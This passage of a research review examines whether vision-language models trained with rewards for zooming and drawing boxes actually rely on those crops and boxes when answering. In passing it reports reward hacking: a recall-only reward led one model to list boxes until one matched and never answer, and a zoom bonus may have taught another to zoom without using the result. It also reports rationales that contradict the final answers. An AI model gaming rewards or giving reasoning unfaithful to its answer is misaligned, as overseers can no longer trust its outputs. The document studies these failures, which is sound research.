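| GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 8.3% | 31.2% | 75.9% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.3% | 7.7% | 11.4% | 85.3% | 92.7% |

The best evidence that models can depend on their crops for good reason comes from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost 44 points on VisualNeedle when its crops were black. The tool had added nearly that many points in the first place, so confusion over the black crops can explain only a few points of the loss. On V* Bench, the same model lost only 13 points. Its answers depended on the crops mainly where they should, when the full photograph wasn't good enough.

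A model that zooms more often does not necessarily depend more on zooming. On VisualNeedle, GPT-5.4 averaged 11 calls per question and Gemini 3.1 Pro fewer than 4, but Gemini gained more than twice as much from its calls.

### Difficulty, saturation or training?

DeepEyes doesn't seem to use its crops even on hard questions, so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. On VisualProbe, an open-ended test with small targets, it scored 42.9% both with and without its tool, and 44.2% with random crops. It had plenty of room to improve, since zooming raised Mini-o3's score on the same questions from 33.7% to 55.0%.

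A question can also be hard for a model that already has the necessary detail. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* examined questions that models got wrong at first and right after zooming in on the correct region. In 47% to 73% of these cases, enlarging only the pixels the model had already received was enough to correct the answer. So a crop can help even if it contains no new detail, because the model encodes the region again with more tokens. DeepEyes could get this benefit whenever it cropped the right object.

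Saturation doesn't explain the low gain from DeepEyes's crops either. Even when the model wasn't saturated, its crops on V* Bench had an average gain of only 0.10, compared with 0.55 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

This leaves training as the most plausible explanation for DeepEyes. It started from the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as Pixel Reasoner, Thyme and Mini-o3, so the differences between these four must come from later training. DeepEyes's bonus required at least one zoom and added no reward for a second. In the 191 rollouts on V* Bench, the trained model never requested another crop after seeing the first. Mini-o3, which had no bonus for zooming, often made several calls and benefited more from them. We would expect this pattern if the bonus trained DeepEyes to zoom without using the result. But the developers also used different questions and worked examples, so the comparison can't isolate the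 bonus's effect. DeepEyes may still have learned something useful from training with the tool, a possibility that *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* examines.

The starting model may matter as well. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) applied DeepEyes's training method to Qwen3-VL-8B, which reached an accuracy of 90.05%. About 79% of its remaining errors came mainly from looking in the wrong place. The newer model may depend on its crops and fail when they are bad, but it is equally possible that difficult photographs lead to both bad crops and wrong answers. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring how often its correct answers also came with bad crops, or swapping the crops.

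The training questions can affect what a model learns even when the reward stays the same. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) tested this with the input image instead of crops, training one copy of a model on real images and another on grey canvases, with the same prompts and reward. On one visual task, only the copy trained on real images improved. On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, training on grey canvases produced much of the improvement seen with real images. Rewarding correct answers can therefore improve a model's use of images if the questions require looking, and improve something else if they don't.

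Nobody outside the companies can run such comparisons on Gemini or GPT, because that would require repeating the training with a different reward. The tests with black crops show that these models can use what a zoom returns, but not whether a reward for zooming made the models more or less likely to use it.

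## Evidence from models rewarded for boxing the right region

A reward for IoU is stricter than DeepEyes's bonus for zooming. Its effects are also easier to interpret, because several groups have trained pairs of models that differ mainly in whether accurate boxes are rewarded. Comparing the models in a pair can show whether the reward improves the accuracy of the answers and the placement of the boxes, but further tests are needed to show whether the answers also depend more on the boxes.

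### A box for every sub-question

The model that Peh and colleagues trained answers each sub-question and boxes the evidence for it, then writes a short rationale and a final answer. For the harbour photograph, the sub-questions might be "Where is the ice-cream stall?", "Is there a bucket next to it?" and "What colour is the bucket?".

Their training method, H-GRPO, compares each predicted triplet of question, answer and box with the triplets in a reference solution. The similarity between predicted triplet *i* and reference triplet *j* is

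$$S_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{sim}(q_i, q_j^*) + \mathrm{sim}(a_i, a_j^*) + \mathrm{IoU}(b_i, b_j^*)}{3}$$

Here *q*, *a* and *b* are the sub-question, its answer and its box, and the asterisk marks the reference. A small language model computes sim, which measures how close two sentences are in meaning. If the reference step has no box, the formula leaves out the IoU term and divides by 2.

A model might sensibly ask about the bucket before the stall, so the program doesn't compare the steps in order. It uses Hungarian matching, a standard method for finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It then divides that total by the number of predicted or reference steps, whichever is larger, so padding the solution with extra steps lowers the score *S*. The full reward is

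$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} \cdot \max(0,\, S - 0.5)$$

where the answer reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Good steps therefore count only if the answer is right. But the reverse is also true. Under the gated rewards described earlier, a right answer is worth 1 even with a bad box, whereas here a right answer earns nothing unless the steps score above 0.5.

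Suppose every step has a similarity of 0.8 for the sub-question and 0.9 for its answer. With an IoU of 0.4, *S* is 0.70 and the rollout earns 0.20 on top of the format reward. If the boxes miss completely, *S* is 0.57 and the rollout earns only 0.07. If both similarities also drop to 0.7, *S* falls to 0.47 and the right answer earns no more than a wrong one. The reward therefore gives the model a substantial incentive to draw good boxes, but not to use them.

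A language model wrote the 10,000 reference solutions. For each one, it received the image, the question and the correct answer, and wrote three to six steps leading to that answer. Because the model already had the answer, the steps show a plausible way to reach it rather than how anyone actually found it.

### Small effects in H-GRPO

Peh and colleagues trained several versions of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same supervised starting point. They tested each version on three sets of spatial questions not in the training data. The table shows accuracy on each set and, for two of the sets, the average IoU of the boxes.

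| What earned reward | RoboSpatial | CV-Bench | CV-Bench IoU | EmbSpatial | EmbSpatial IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 69.4% | 69.0% | 0.264 | 49.0% | 0.275 |
| Also sub-questions and their answers | 72.2% | 69.2% | 0.265 | 49.0% | 0.278 |
| Also boxes (H-GRPO) | 70.8% | 69.3% | 0.281 | 51.5% | 0.308 |
| Also boxes, trained in two stages (H-GRPO+) | 67.8% | 69.8% | 0.290 | 52.3% | 0.318 |

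The second and third rows show the effect of adding the box reward. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on RoboSpatial, hardly changed on CV-Bench and rose by 2.5 points on EmbSpatial-Bench. The training settings list a single random seed, so differences this small may be partly due to chance.

The boxes didn't improve much either. IoU rose by 0.016 on CV-Bench, by 0.030 on EmbSpatial-Bench, and by 0.010 and 0.004 on the two parts of RoboSpatial where Peh and colleagues measured it. So the experiment is weak evidence of what would happen if a reward made the boxes much better. H-GRPO+, which first compared the steps in a fixed order and then switched to Hungarian matching, had the best boxes overall but the lowest accuracy of the four on RoboSpatial.

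The threshold of 0.5 complicates the comparison. After supervised training, the average similarities on CV-Bench were 0.64 for the sub-questions, 0.66 for their answers and 0.26 for the boxes. The average of all three is 0.52, barely above the threshold. If the version without a box reward averages only the other two terms, as the formula does for steps without a reference box, its score is 0.65. Scores on the training questions were probably higher, but the difference would remain. Removing the box term would then also let more right answers receive a reward, which might be why that version did so well on RoboSpatial.

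Peh and colleagues also checked whether right answers came with more accurate boxes. For the four versions in the table, the correlation between IoU and correctness was between 0.15 and 0.19 on CV-Bench and EmbSpatial-Bench, and slightly negative on RoboSpatial. For H-GRPO on EmbSpatial-Bench, the published figures imply an average IoU of about 0.34 for right answers and 0.27 for wrong ones.

A correlation like this can arise even if the answers don't depend on the boxes, but it helps estimate how much the better boxes could have contributed to accuracy. On EmbSpatial-Bench, a 0.1 increase in IoU went with roughly 4 more points of accuracy. Even if better boxes caused that whole increase, the 0.03 improvement in IoU from the reward would account for only about 1.3 of the 2.5 points gained. The rest would have to come from something else, such as chance or a general improvement in finding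 objects.

The correlations also give no sign that the box reward tied the answers more closely to the boxes. We might expect a closer tie to strengthen the correlation, but it rose only from 0.164 to 0.176 on CV-Bench and fell from 0.181 to 0.171 on EmbSpatial-Bench.

### A larger gain with better boxes

TreeVGR is a more powerful test because its reward changed the boxes much more. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning*, trained this 7-billion-parameter model to write boxes into its reasoning. The model gets no crops back, so the boxes can help only as text. The reward is the sum of an answer reward, a format reward and the average of two IoU terms:

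$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \max_i \mathrm{IoU}(\hat b_i, b_k), \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_k \mathrm{IoU}(\hat b_i, b_k)$$

There are *M* reference boxes *b* and *N* predicted boxes *b̂*. Recall measures how well the best prediction covers each reference box, and precision measures how well each prediction fits some reference box. If the model boxes the bucket perfectly but adds four boxes elsewhere, recall is still 1 and precision is 0.2. If the question concerns two buckets and the model boxes only one, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5.

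The researchers also built a test, TreeBench, with 405 difficult questions about crowded photographs. The objects in question cover 3% of the picture on average. They ran reinforcement learning with different rewards from the same supervised starting model:

| Reward | TreeBench | TreeBench IoU | V* Bench | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0% | 0.234 | 76.4% | 48.4% |
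| Answer and format | 38.0% | 0.272 | 87.9% | 51.6% |
| Also precision | 45.4% | 0.206 | 89.5% | 52.6% |
| Also recall | 0.0% | 0.783 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Also precision and recall | 50.4% | 0.440 | 91.1% | 54.9% |

The full box reward raised accuracy on TreeBench by 12.4 points compared with rewarding only the answer and format, or about 50 more right answers out of 405. That gain is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but the ablation didn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. On V* Bench, the gain was six questions. All the versions had been trained for that test, since many of the training questions came from the V* training set.

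When the box reward used recall alone, the model earned it without doing the task, by listing boxes until one matched each reference. Its responses grew so long that it never gave an answer, even though the answer reward was still in place.

The version with precision alone is harder to explain. Its accuracy on TreeBench rose by 7.4 points, although its IoU fell from 0.272 to 0.206. The IoU score in the table penalises missing boxes but evidently not extra ones, since the version that listed everything scored 0.783. The precision version may have drawn fewer boxes and placed each one better. Still, well over half of the gain in accuracy came without better coverage of the evidence, which weakens the paper's suggestion that accuracy rose because the model located the evidence more completely.

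### Boxes, points and other matched runs

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, compared two ways of marking objects. They trained Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google, to insert either a box or a single point whenever its reasoning mentions an important object. For example, the model might write "the red bucket" followed by its coordinates. A second model matches these mentions to the reference objects, whose labels may be worded differently. The reward is IoU for boxes and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for points, based on whether each point falls inside a different reference object.

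| Benchmark | Boxes, no location reward | Boxes, with reward | Points, no location reward | Points, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TallyBench (counting) | 37.2% | 38.8% | 39.0% | 39.3% |
| CountQA (counting) | 10.7% | 11.2% | 12.3% | 11.7% |
| VSR | 66.8% | 68.1% | 65.4% | 64.7% |
| EmbSpatial | 57.6% | 59.9% | 60.3% | 60.9% |
| SpatialMQA | 37.6% | 38.7% | 39.1% | 39.0% |
| MultihopSpatial | 34.9% | 37.7% | 37.0% | 37.0% |

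The box reward raised accuracy on all six benchmarks, by 1.6 points on average. The point reward made no difference on average. All six gains come from the same pair of training runs, so they are weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the point reward gives the model less to learn from. IoU rises gradually as a box gets closer to its target, while a point near the target's edge earns as much as one in the middle, and a point just outside earns nothing. This is plausible, but the averages allow another explanation. Without a location reward, the model that wrote points scored 42.2% on average and the model that wrote boxes scored 40.8%. The box reward raised the box model's score to 42.4%. It may therefore have made up for boxes being harder to get right, without giving the model an ability that the point model lacked.

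If bad boxes had been misleading the model, that would suggest its answers depended on them, but the comparison can't distinguish this from a general improvement in perception.

The paper concludes more broadly that models "think better" when their thoughts are tied to image regions. This conclusion rests partly on a comparison with a model that reasoned without coordinates. That model's responses kept getting shorter during reinforcement learning, and its EmbSpatial-Bench score fell from 49.1% before any of this training to 20.5% after it. The large gap between it and the models that wrote coordinates therefore reflects a failed training run as well as any benefit of pointing.

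*RSVideo* (2026) reports another matched comparison, on video of the ground seen from above. Adding a reward for locating the evidence in time and space raised accuracy from 36.9% to 38.9%, and raised the scores for finding the right moment and the right region by 4.2 and 4.5 points. A different reward, which encouraged the model to leave out background, raised accuracy slightly more, by 2.2 points, but raised the score for finding the right moment by only 0.9. Here too, the gain in accuracy doesn't closely match the improvement in locating the evidence.

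Box rewards can also lower answer accuracy, depending on how they are combined with other rewards. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) used one reward for accurate boxes and another for consistency between rationale and answer. When they added these to the ordinary reward, the rationales contradicted the answers less often, but accuracy fell. When they multiplied the rewards, both consistency and accuracy got worse. It worked better to set a minimum level for each property and raise that property's weight whenever the average in a batch of rollouts fell below the minimum. Inconsistency dropped from 24.5% to 1.7%, and accuracy was higher than with ordinary GRPO.

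That method changes several rewards together, so it can't isolate the effect of the boxes. But Kancheti and colleagues also tested TreeVGR and found that its rationales, too, often disagreed with its answers. So a model can receive a strong reward for accurate boxes, answer more accurately as a result, and still write reasoning that supports a different answer.

### Masking, hints and attention

The accuracy figures don't show whether the models used their boxes. Peh and colleagues' masking test lowered the accuracy of H-GRPO+ by 20 points on CV-Bench, 11 on RoboSpatial and 15 on EmbSpatial-Bench. This doesn't show whether the model used its boxes either, because the test concerns the regions, not the written boxes.

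Peh and colleagues report no control with random masks of the same size, in either the main text or the appendix. This control is especially important here because the model draws boxes for several sub-questions, which may together cover a large part of the photograph. They also didn't mask the boxes of the version without a box reward, so the drops can't be attributed to the reward.

On TreeBench, Wang, Li and colleagues masked the objects needed for each question and tested six general models that had not had TreeVGR's training. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 29.1% for GPT-4o, from 54.1% to 33.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 37.0% to 31.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model from which TreeVGR was trained. Accuracy can therefore drop by around 20 points in models that never received this reward for their boxes, so the drops in H-GRPO+ are not evidence that its reward made any difference.

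A second experiment on TreeBench comes closer to testing whether models depend on written boxes. The researchers put the correct coordinates into the prompt as a hint, and all six models improved by 2.5 to 6.9 points. Coordinates in text can therefore help a model answer, even without a crop. A model may not make the same use of coordinates it wrote itself, since a hint in the prompt is always right and the model may treat it as an instruction.

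Perfect hints raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 6.7 points, to 43.7%, while TreeVGR reached 50.4% with its own far from perfect boxes. Better coordinates in the text alone therefore probably don't explain TreeVGR's whole gain. Training may have taught it to use boxes better than the original model does. It may also have improved its vision or reasoning in ways unrelated to the boxes it outputs.

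Wang, Li and colleagues offer as further evidence attention maps, which show the parts of the image the model gave most weight to. In several examples the maps match the boxes, and the researchers conclude that the boxes guide the model's focus. But they averaged the attention over the tokens that make up the boxes, so the maps show which regions the model gave weight to while writing the coordinates. A model that boxed the bucket and then guessed its colour would produce the same map. The researchers also describe a failure in which the box was accurate but, in their view, the model's background knowledge overrode the visual information.

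Readable steps are no better as evidence that a model's answer follows from its reasoning. Peh and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rate four models' reasoning for interpretability, and H-GRPO scored highest, at 4.73 out of 5. But in one of their own examples, H-GRPO's final answer contradicts its reasoning. It locates all the relevant objects and identifies the sofa as the furthest from the viewer, then answers that the sofa is the nearest.

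### When the box is the answer

When an IoU reward scores a model's final answer, the intermediate step is the rationale. Such models provide evidence of how rewarding location affects the accompanying reasoning, but not of what happens when developers reward intermediate boxes.

In *Think Before You Locate*, Dukre, Kolli and colleagues (2026) studied medical questions that require comparing several scans, for example to find what has changed since an earlier one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write a rationale followed by a box, then applied GRPO with rewards for IoU and format. On 9,630 test questions, average IoU rose by only 0.37 points on a scale of 100. Results varied across the eight types of question. IoU rose by 3.1 points for tracking a structure across images but fell by 4.6 points for concept grounding, in which the model must recognise the same kind of lesion or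 structure in very different images.

Dukre and colleagues suggest that the model is rewarded for overlap whether or not it has identified the right finding, but they did not test this. Their 9-billion-parameter model gained 0.2 points on the same type of question, so the harm isn't general. In a smaller experiment with three training seeds, GRPO changed the overall average by 0.06 points. They also initially measured a drop of 3 to 5 points, which came from a lower image resolution in the exported model. Several effects in this section are smaller than that error.

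Unlike the studies of intermediate boxes, this one changed the step and left the images alone. When Dukre and colleagues made the 4-billion-parameter model answer without a rationale, average IoU fell by 2.9 points. When they gave it a rationale written for a different type of question, IoU fell by 12.2 points. The box therefore depends on the text before it. However, the larger drop may mainly show that irrelevant text disrupts the model's output. A rationale that pointed to the wrong place in the same scans would have been a better test, because one could check whether the box moved there.

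They ran both tests on the model before GRPO, so the tests don't show whether the IoU reward strengthened or weakened this dependence. Training on rationales raised scores on the two types of question about differences between scans by 16.1 and 14.7 points compared with a similar model trained only on boxes. Surprisingly, skipping the rationale at test time lowered each score by less than one point. The model had apparently learned something from the rationales that it could use without writing one.

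Two other studies suggest that rewarding the final box does little to improve the reasoning before it. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, which concerns finding the object a person needs from a description of their intention, reports that reinforcement learning with an IoU reward produced more cases in which a correct box followed reasoning that did not match it. Yan, Chen and Zou (2026), in *Start Small, Think Big*, found that models trained with a similar reward located objects better when they skipped the reasoning. The best average IoU without reasoning was 39.6, while a model that reasoned first reached 34.3.

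### A warning from 2020

Better accuracy after training on the right regions doesn't prove that the regions caused the improvement. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) showed this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, which studied an earlier generation of models that answered questions about images. Two training methods, HINT and SCR, aimed to make answers more sensitive to the parts of the image that people considered relevant. Both raised accuracy by 8 to 9 points on VQA-CPv2, a test whose most frequent answers differ from those in its training data, so "red" may be the usual colour in training but unusual in the test.

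Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version, they reversed the human ratings, so the model learned to rely on the regions people had considered irrelevant. In another, they chose the ratings at random.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

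The wrong regions worked as well as the right ones. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra training objective, whatever its target, made the model fit its training data less closely. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. The model then relied less on which answers had been common in training, which helped on a test where those answers were no longer common. To check this, they dropped the regions and penalised the model, on just 1% of the training data, for giving any answer a high score. Test accuracy rose to 48.9%.

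Training on the right regions had some effect on which regions the models relied on. It reduced the share of correct answers for which the most influential region was irrelevant. But that share was still 70% for HINT and 80% for SCR, and the reduction did not increase accuracy.

This explanation may not apply to current models, which are far larger and learn differently. TreeVGR also improved on several benchmarks, none of which was built to penalize familiar answers. The control is still worth copying in a third training run, with reference boxes around the wrong object, such as the seagull. The wrong boxes should be about as large as the right ones and follow a rule the model can learn, because a reward for boxing a random spot would be mostly noise.

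This third model would get the same practice at writing coordinates and the same extra training signal on questions where all its answers are right. If its accuracy rose less than that of the model rewarded for correct boxes, the location of the boxes would matter, but perhaps only because learning to find the right objects had improved the other model's vision. The ablations of H-GRPO, TreeVGR and Zhang and colleagues' models compare rewarding correct boxes with giving no box reward, and none includes a model rewarded for wrong boxes.

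### Accuracy, location and dependence

Rewarding accurate boxes can make answers more accurate. TreeVGR is the best example, and most of the other gains are between zero and three points. But the reward doesn't always help, as the results for RoboSpatial and for points show. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from finding the evidence, because there is no control for wrong regions.

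The boxes themselves generally get better, because the model is rewarded for better boxes. However, a model that has stopped doing its task can also get a high location score, as the recall-only version of TreeVGR shows.

It is still unknown whether the reward makes answers depend more or less on the boxes. The masking results would look much the same either way, and the accuracy gains are compatible with both. TreeVGR would be a good candidate for the test in which researchers move the written boxes in both models, because its versions with and without the box reward both learned to write boxes before reinforcement learning.

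## Perception steps that help during training but are not used when answering

TreeVGR answered more accurately with its own imperfect boxes than its starting model did with perfect ones, so training probably improved something besides the boxes. Perhaps practice at drawing boxes made the model better at finding small objects. Such a model might read the bucket's colour directly from the full photograph, where the starting model would have missed the bucket. The box would then not contribute to the answer, but drawing boxes during training would still account for part of the model's accuracy.

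To detect whether a perception step helps during training, researchers need to train matched models with and without the step, then test both without it. The model trained without the step is essential because reinforcement learning on visual questions tends to improve accuracy on its own.

### How much of the improvement needs the tool

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* followed two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, through 1,600 updates of reinforcement learning with a zoom tool. Only Qwen3-VL-8B had already been trained to zoom. The reward depended only on the final answer. The researchers tested 21 checkpoints of each model, including the starting point, on six benchmarks of small details, with and without the tool. The table shows average accuracy.

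| Model | Without tool, start | Without tool, end | With tool, start | With tool, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4% | 63.4% | 41.9% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0% | 69.3% | 61.2% | 74.2% |

Both models improved by 15 points or more without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL was more than 6 points worse with the tool at the start and 2 points better with it at the end. Qwen3-VL's advantage from the tool shrank from 8.2 points to 4.9.

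To summarise the whole course of training, the researchers calculate a tool contribution ratio. Let *f*(*t*) be the change in tool-free accuracy since the start of training, and *d*(*t*) the change in the gap between accuracy with and without the tool. The ratio is

$$S_{\text{tool}} = \frac{\int |d(t)|\,dt}{\int |f(t)|\,dt + \int |d(t)|\,dt}$$

The share was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.20 to 0.41 and 0.10 to 0.31. The researchers conclude that general learning accounts for over 70% of the progress. The word "progress" fits Qwen2.5-VL better than Qwen3-VL, because the formula uses absolute values and Qwen3-VL's gap moved in the wrong direction. Its 0.22 is therefore a share of the total change, not of the improvement.

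The study also splits the gap into gains and harms. If *F* is the set of questions that the model gets wrong without the tool and *S* the set it gets right, the gap at any checkpoint is

$$G = P(F, \text{zoom}, \text{right}) + P(F, \text{no zoom}, \text{right}) - P(S, \text{zoom}, \text{wrong}) - P(S, \text{no zoom}, \text{wrong})$$

Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right without the tool. With the tool, it corrects six of the other 40 by zooming and one without zooming. It also loses three of its 60 right answers after zooming and one without zooming. The gap between its accuracy with and without the tool is 6 + 1 − 3 − 1, or 3 points. Some answers change without a zoom because the tool's description in the instructions can affect them even if the model never calls the tool. When the researchers showed the starting models this description but blocked the calls, accuracy fell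 by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL.

Training mainly made zooming less harmful. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL could answer without the tool, it got 39.8% wrong when it zoomed at the start of training and 4.4% at the end. For Qwen3-VL, the figure fell from 15.7% to 6.8%. Zooming did not become clearly better at correcting the mistakes that the models made without it. Qwen2.5-VL corrected 9.7% of these at the start and 13.2% at the end, and Qwen3-VL corrected 41.1% and 36.6%, with overlapping confidence intervals in both cases. The questions that the models still fail without the tool late in training are harder, which makes progress look smaller than it was. But there was little improvement even on questions that a model had failed without the tool from the beginning and still failed.

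Some questions still required zooming after training. The researchers inspected questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed before and after training, with and without the tool. They sampled 100 where the trained model hadn't zoomed and judged that it should have in 82. In another 99 the model did zoom, but it cropped the wrong region in 52, and in 37 it answered wrongly even though the crop contained the evidence.

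In a control experiment, the researchers trained both models again in the same way but without the tool. Their final tool-free accuracy differed by less than one point from that of the models trained with it. The questions and the answer reward were enough to produce the improvement, and practice at zooming added nothing measurable. This points to a simpler explanation of the results than the models having absorbed the skill of zooming.

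### Agents that stop zooming

*Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) found some evidence that practice with a tool can help a model that later stops using it. The researchers started from Mini-o3, a model that could already zoom, and trained it on 1,200 questions about three-dimensional space, such as which of two objects is higher or which way a person is facing. These questions often require an overview of the scene, so zooming helps with only some of them. The reward depended only on the answer. At first the model used zoom in about 20% of rollouts, but within 80 updates this had fallen to about 2%, while accuracy on the test, 3DSRBench, kept rising. The paper calls this tool-use collapse.

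They repeated the training with the tool banned throughout, with the zooming bonus from *DeepEyes*, and with an extra term that rewards entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The extra term encourages variety and applies only when average entropy falls below a target.

| Training | Tool | Accuracy | Rollouts with a zoom, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
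| Answer reward | allowed | 59.2% | 20% → 2% |
| Answer reward | banned | 58.1% | 0% |
| Answer reward and zoom bonus | allowed | 59.9% | 20% → 100% |
| Answer reward and entropy term | allowed | 62.9% | 20% → 3% |
| Answer reward and entropy term | banned | 57.8% | 0% |

Kim and colleagues describe the tool as scaffolding that supports learning and can then be removed. Their first piece of evidence is that banning the tool lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, even though the model allowed to use it had almost stopped zooming by the end of training. This is weak evidence because they report only one result per method, and in a similar comparison for Qwen2.5-VL, banning the tool raised accuracy by 0.8 points.

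The entropy results are more convincing. The entropy term raised accuracy by 3.7 points when the model could zoom and lowered it slightly when it couldn't. If variety in the written reasoning were all that mattered, the term should have helped in both cases. Only about 3% of rollouts still contained a zoom, so the remaining zooms probably can't explain the 5.1-point gap between the two models with the entropy term. The model also still reached 62.5% when Kim and colleagues switched the term off after 60 of the roughly 100 updates, which fits the scaffolding account.

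Kim and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts per question partway through training and compared the crops. The bonus roughly tripled the number of crops but did not increase exploration. The crops overlapped as much as before, with an average IoU of 0.557 compared with 0.554 without the bonus. With the entropy term, the average was 0.494. In one example, the question was whether a man was facing a dressing room or a baby. The model trained on the answer reward alone kept cropping the man's upper body, while the model with the entropy term also cropped the pushchair.

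The three methods ranked in the same order on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical images, where a different model had tools for reading text, detecting objects and outlining regions. Accuracy was 46.3% with the answer reward, 47.2% with the bonus and 48.8% with the entropy term. None of these experiments includes a model that never learned to zoom. Even when the tool was banned, Mini-o3 had already been trained to zoom, so the experiments may understate the benefit of that training.

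### Learning from boxes and answering without them

*iVGR* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison for boxes. It tests the released DeepEyes and TreeVGR models with only the instructions changed, so that they reason in plain text, without crops or boxes. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 74.1% to 75.1% for DeepEyes and from 74.7% to 75.7% for TreeVGR. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model for both, scored 70.1%. The two models therefore kept most of their gains from training without using the step they had been trained on.

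Zhang and colleagues then built a training method around this observation. For each question, the model produces one group of rollouts with boxes and another in plain text. The rollouts with boxes earn TreeVGR's rewards for format, answer and box accuracy. The text rollouts earn rewards for format and answer, plus a "consistency reward" that compares their rationale with another rollout's rather than with their own answer. A larger language model checks whether the text describes the same visual content as the best rollout with boxes found so far for that question. This reference rollout must have the right answer and a box score above 0.3. The text rollout gets 1 if its description matches the reference, 0.7 if it leaves something out or adds something, 0.3 if it does both, and 0 if it contradicts the reference.

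The ablation separates the effects of practice at drawing boxes from those of training on the questions. All versions started from the same model, which had learned both formats from examples. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Reinforcement learning on | Answering in plain text | Answering with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 67.1% | 66.5% |
| Text rollouts | 69.1% | – |
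| Rollouts with boxes | 71.1% | 70.8% |
| Both, without the consistency reward | 71.0% | – |
| Both, with the consistency reward (iVGR) | 72.4% | 71.5% |

The model that practised with boxes scored 2 points higher than the model that practised in text, although neither wrote any boxes in the test. We would expect this if drawing boxes improves perception in a way that carries over to ordinary answers. But the boxes also came with a reward based on reference positions, so the benefit may come from that extra information rather than from writing coordinates. Or perhaps any additional objective would have helped, as in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments with irrelevant regions.

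Zhang and colleagues also tried restricting the references for the consistency reward to rollouts whose boxes barely overlapped with the right region. Accuracy was still 0.5 points higher than without the reward, compared with 1.4 points higher when the references were well placed. The position of the boxes therefore seems to matter, but about a third of the gain didn't depend on it.

iVGR can still draw boxes when asked. On TreeBench, their average IoU was 0.416, slightly better than the 0.387 of the model that trained only with boxes. But iVGR answered 44.9% of the questions correctly in plain text and 42.0% with boxes. Real crops were another matter. When Zhang and colleagues cropped the regions that the model had boxed and returned the crops together with the full picture, average accuracy on V* Bench and the two versions of HR-Bench rose from 80.1% to 82.7%. Practice had replaced the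 written coordinates, but not the enlarged pixels.

### What dependence can cost

Two of iVGR's mistakes show why a model might answer better without drawing boxes. In one, the model was asked how many computers were on a table. It boxed only some of them and gave a number that was too low. When it answered in plain text, it listed the computers along the table and counted them correctly. If the first count was based on the boxes, the missing boxes made it wrong. They would also have made the error easier to notice, because anyone looking at the picture could have seen that some computers had no box.

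The other question asked for the hazard numbers on a storage container. The model drew an accurate box around the container but then misread the label. When it answered in plain text, it read the numbers correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing coordinates distracts the model from reading. A reviewer who saw the accurate box would have had more confidence in the wrong answer. Both cases are single examples, and two rollouts can differ by chance. Adding the missing boxes to the first rollout and letting the model continue would have shown whether the count depended on the boxes.

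Zhang and colleagues also grouped HR-Bench 8K questions by the accuracy of the model's boxes. DeepEyes did better with crops than in plain text when the IoU was above 0.5, and worse when the boxes were poor. The researchers take this as a sign that bad crops lead the model to wrong answers, which would make DeepEyes resemble model P, the imaginary model that answers through its box. But random crops hardly changed DeepEyes's answers in the audits of individual crops. Another explanation is that a good box shows the model found the object in that rollout, which makes a right answer more likely whether or not the answer used the crop. The plain-text answer comes from a separate rollout, in which the model may not have found the object.

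### Zooming only to make the training data

In *Zooming without Zooming*, Wei, He and colleagues (2026) use a method they call region-to-image distillation to train a model that never zooms. Larger models receive a crop that covers less than a tenth of a photograph, write a question about it and agree on an answer. The smaller model then learns to answer that question from the full photograph, with a box drawn around the region during training but not during testing.

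After training on 74,000 such questions, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 81.9% on four benchmarks from a single look at each picture. The original model scored 76.5% without a zoom tool and 79.1% with one. The trained model was about ten times as fast as the models that zoomed.

Part of the gain comes from having good teachers, so the important comparison is with questions the same teachers wrote while looking at the whole photograph. With 10,000 training questions of each kind, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 66.9% for questions from whole photographs, 68.0% for questions from crops without a drawn box, and 70.9% for questions from crops with one. Drawing the box on training pictures therefore improved the model's accuracy on benchmark pictures without boxes.

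Wei and colleagues also measured a "zooming gap", the difference between a model's accuracy when it receives the right crop and its accuracy when it receives only the full photograph. On their own test of 845 questions, training reduced the gap from 25.2 to 15.3 points. Accuracy on full photographs rose by 20.2 points, from 37.9% to 58.1%, and accuracy on crops rose by 10.3. So about half of the improvement on full photographs came from recognising what the crop already showed clearly, and the other half from finding it in the full photograph. The same procedure produced the test and the training questions, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is. The remaining 15-point gap means that actually zooming in could still improve accuracy substantially.

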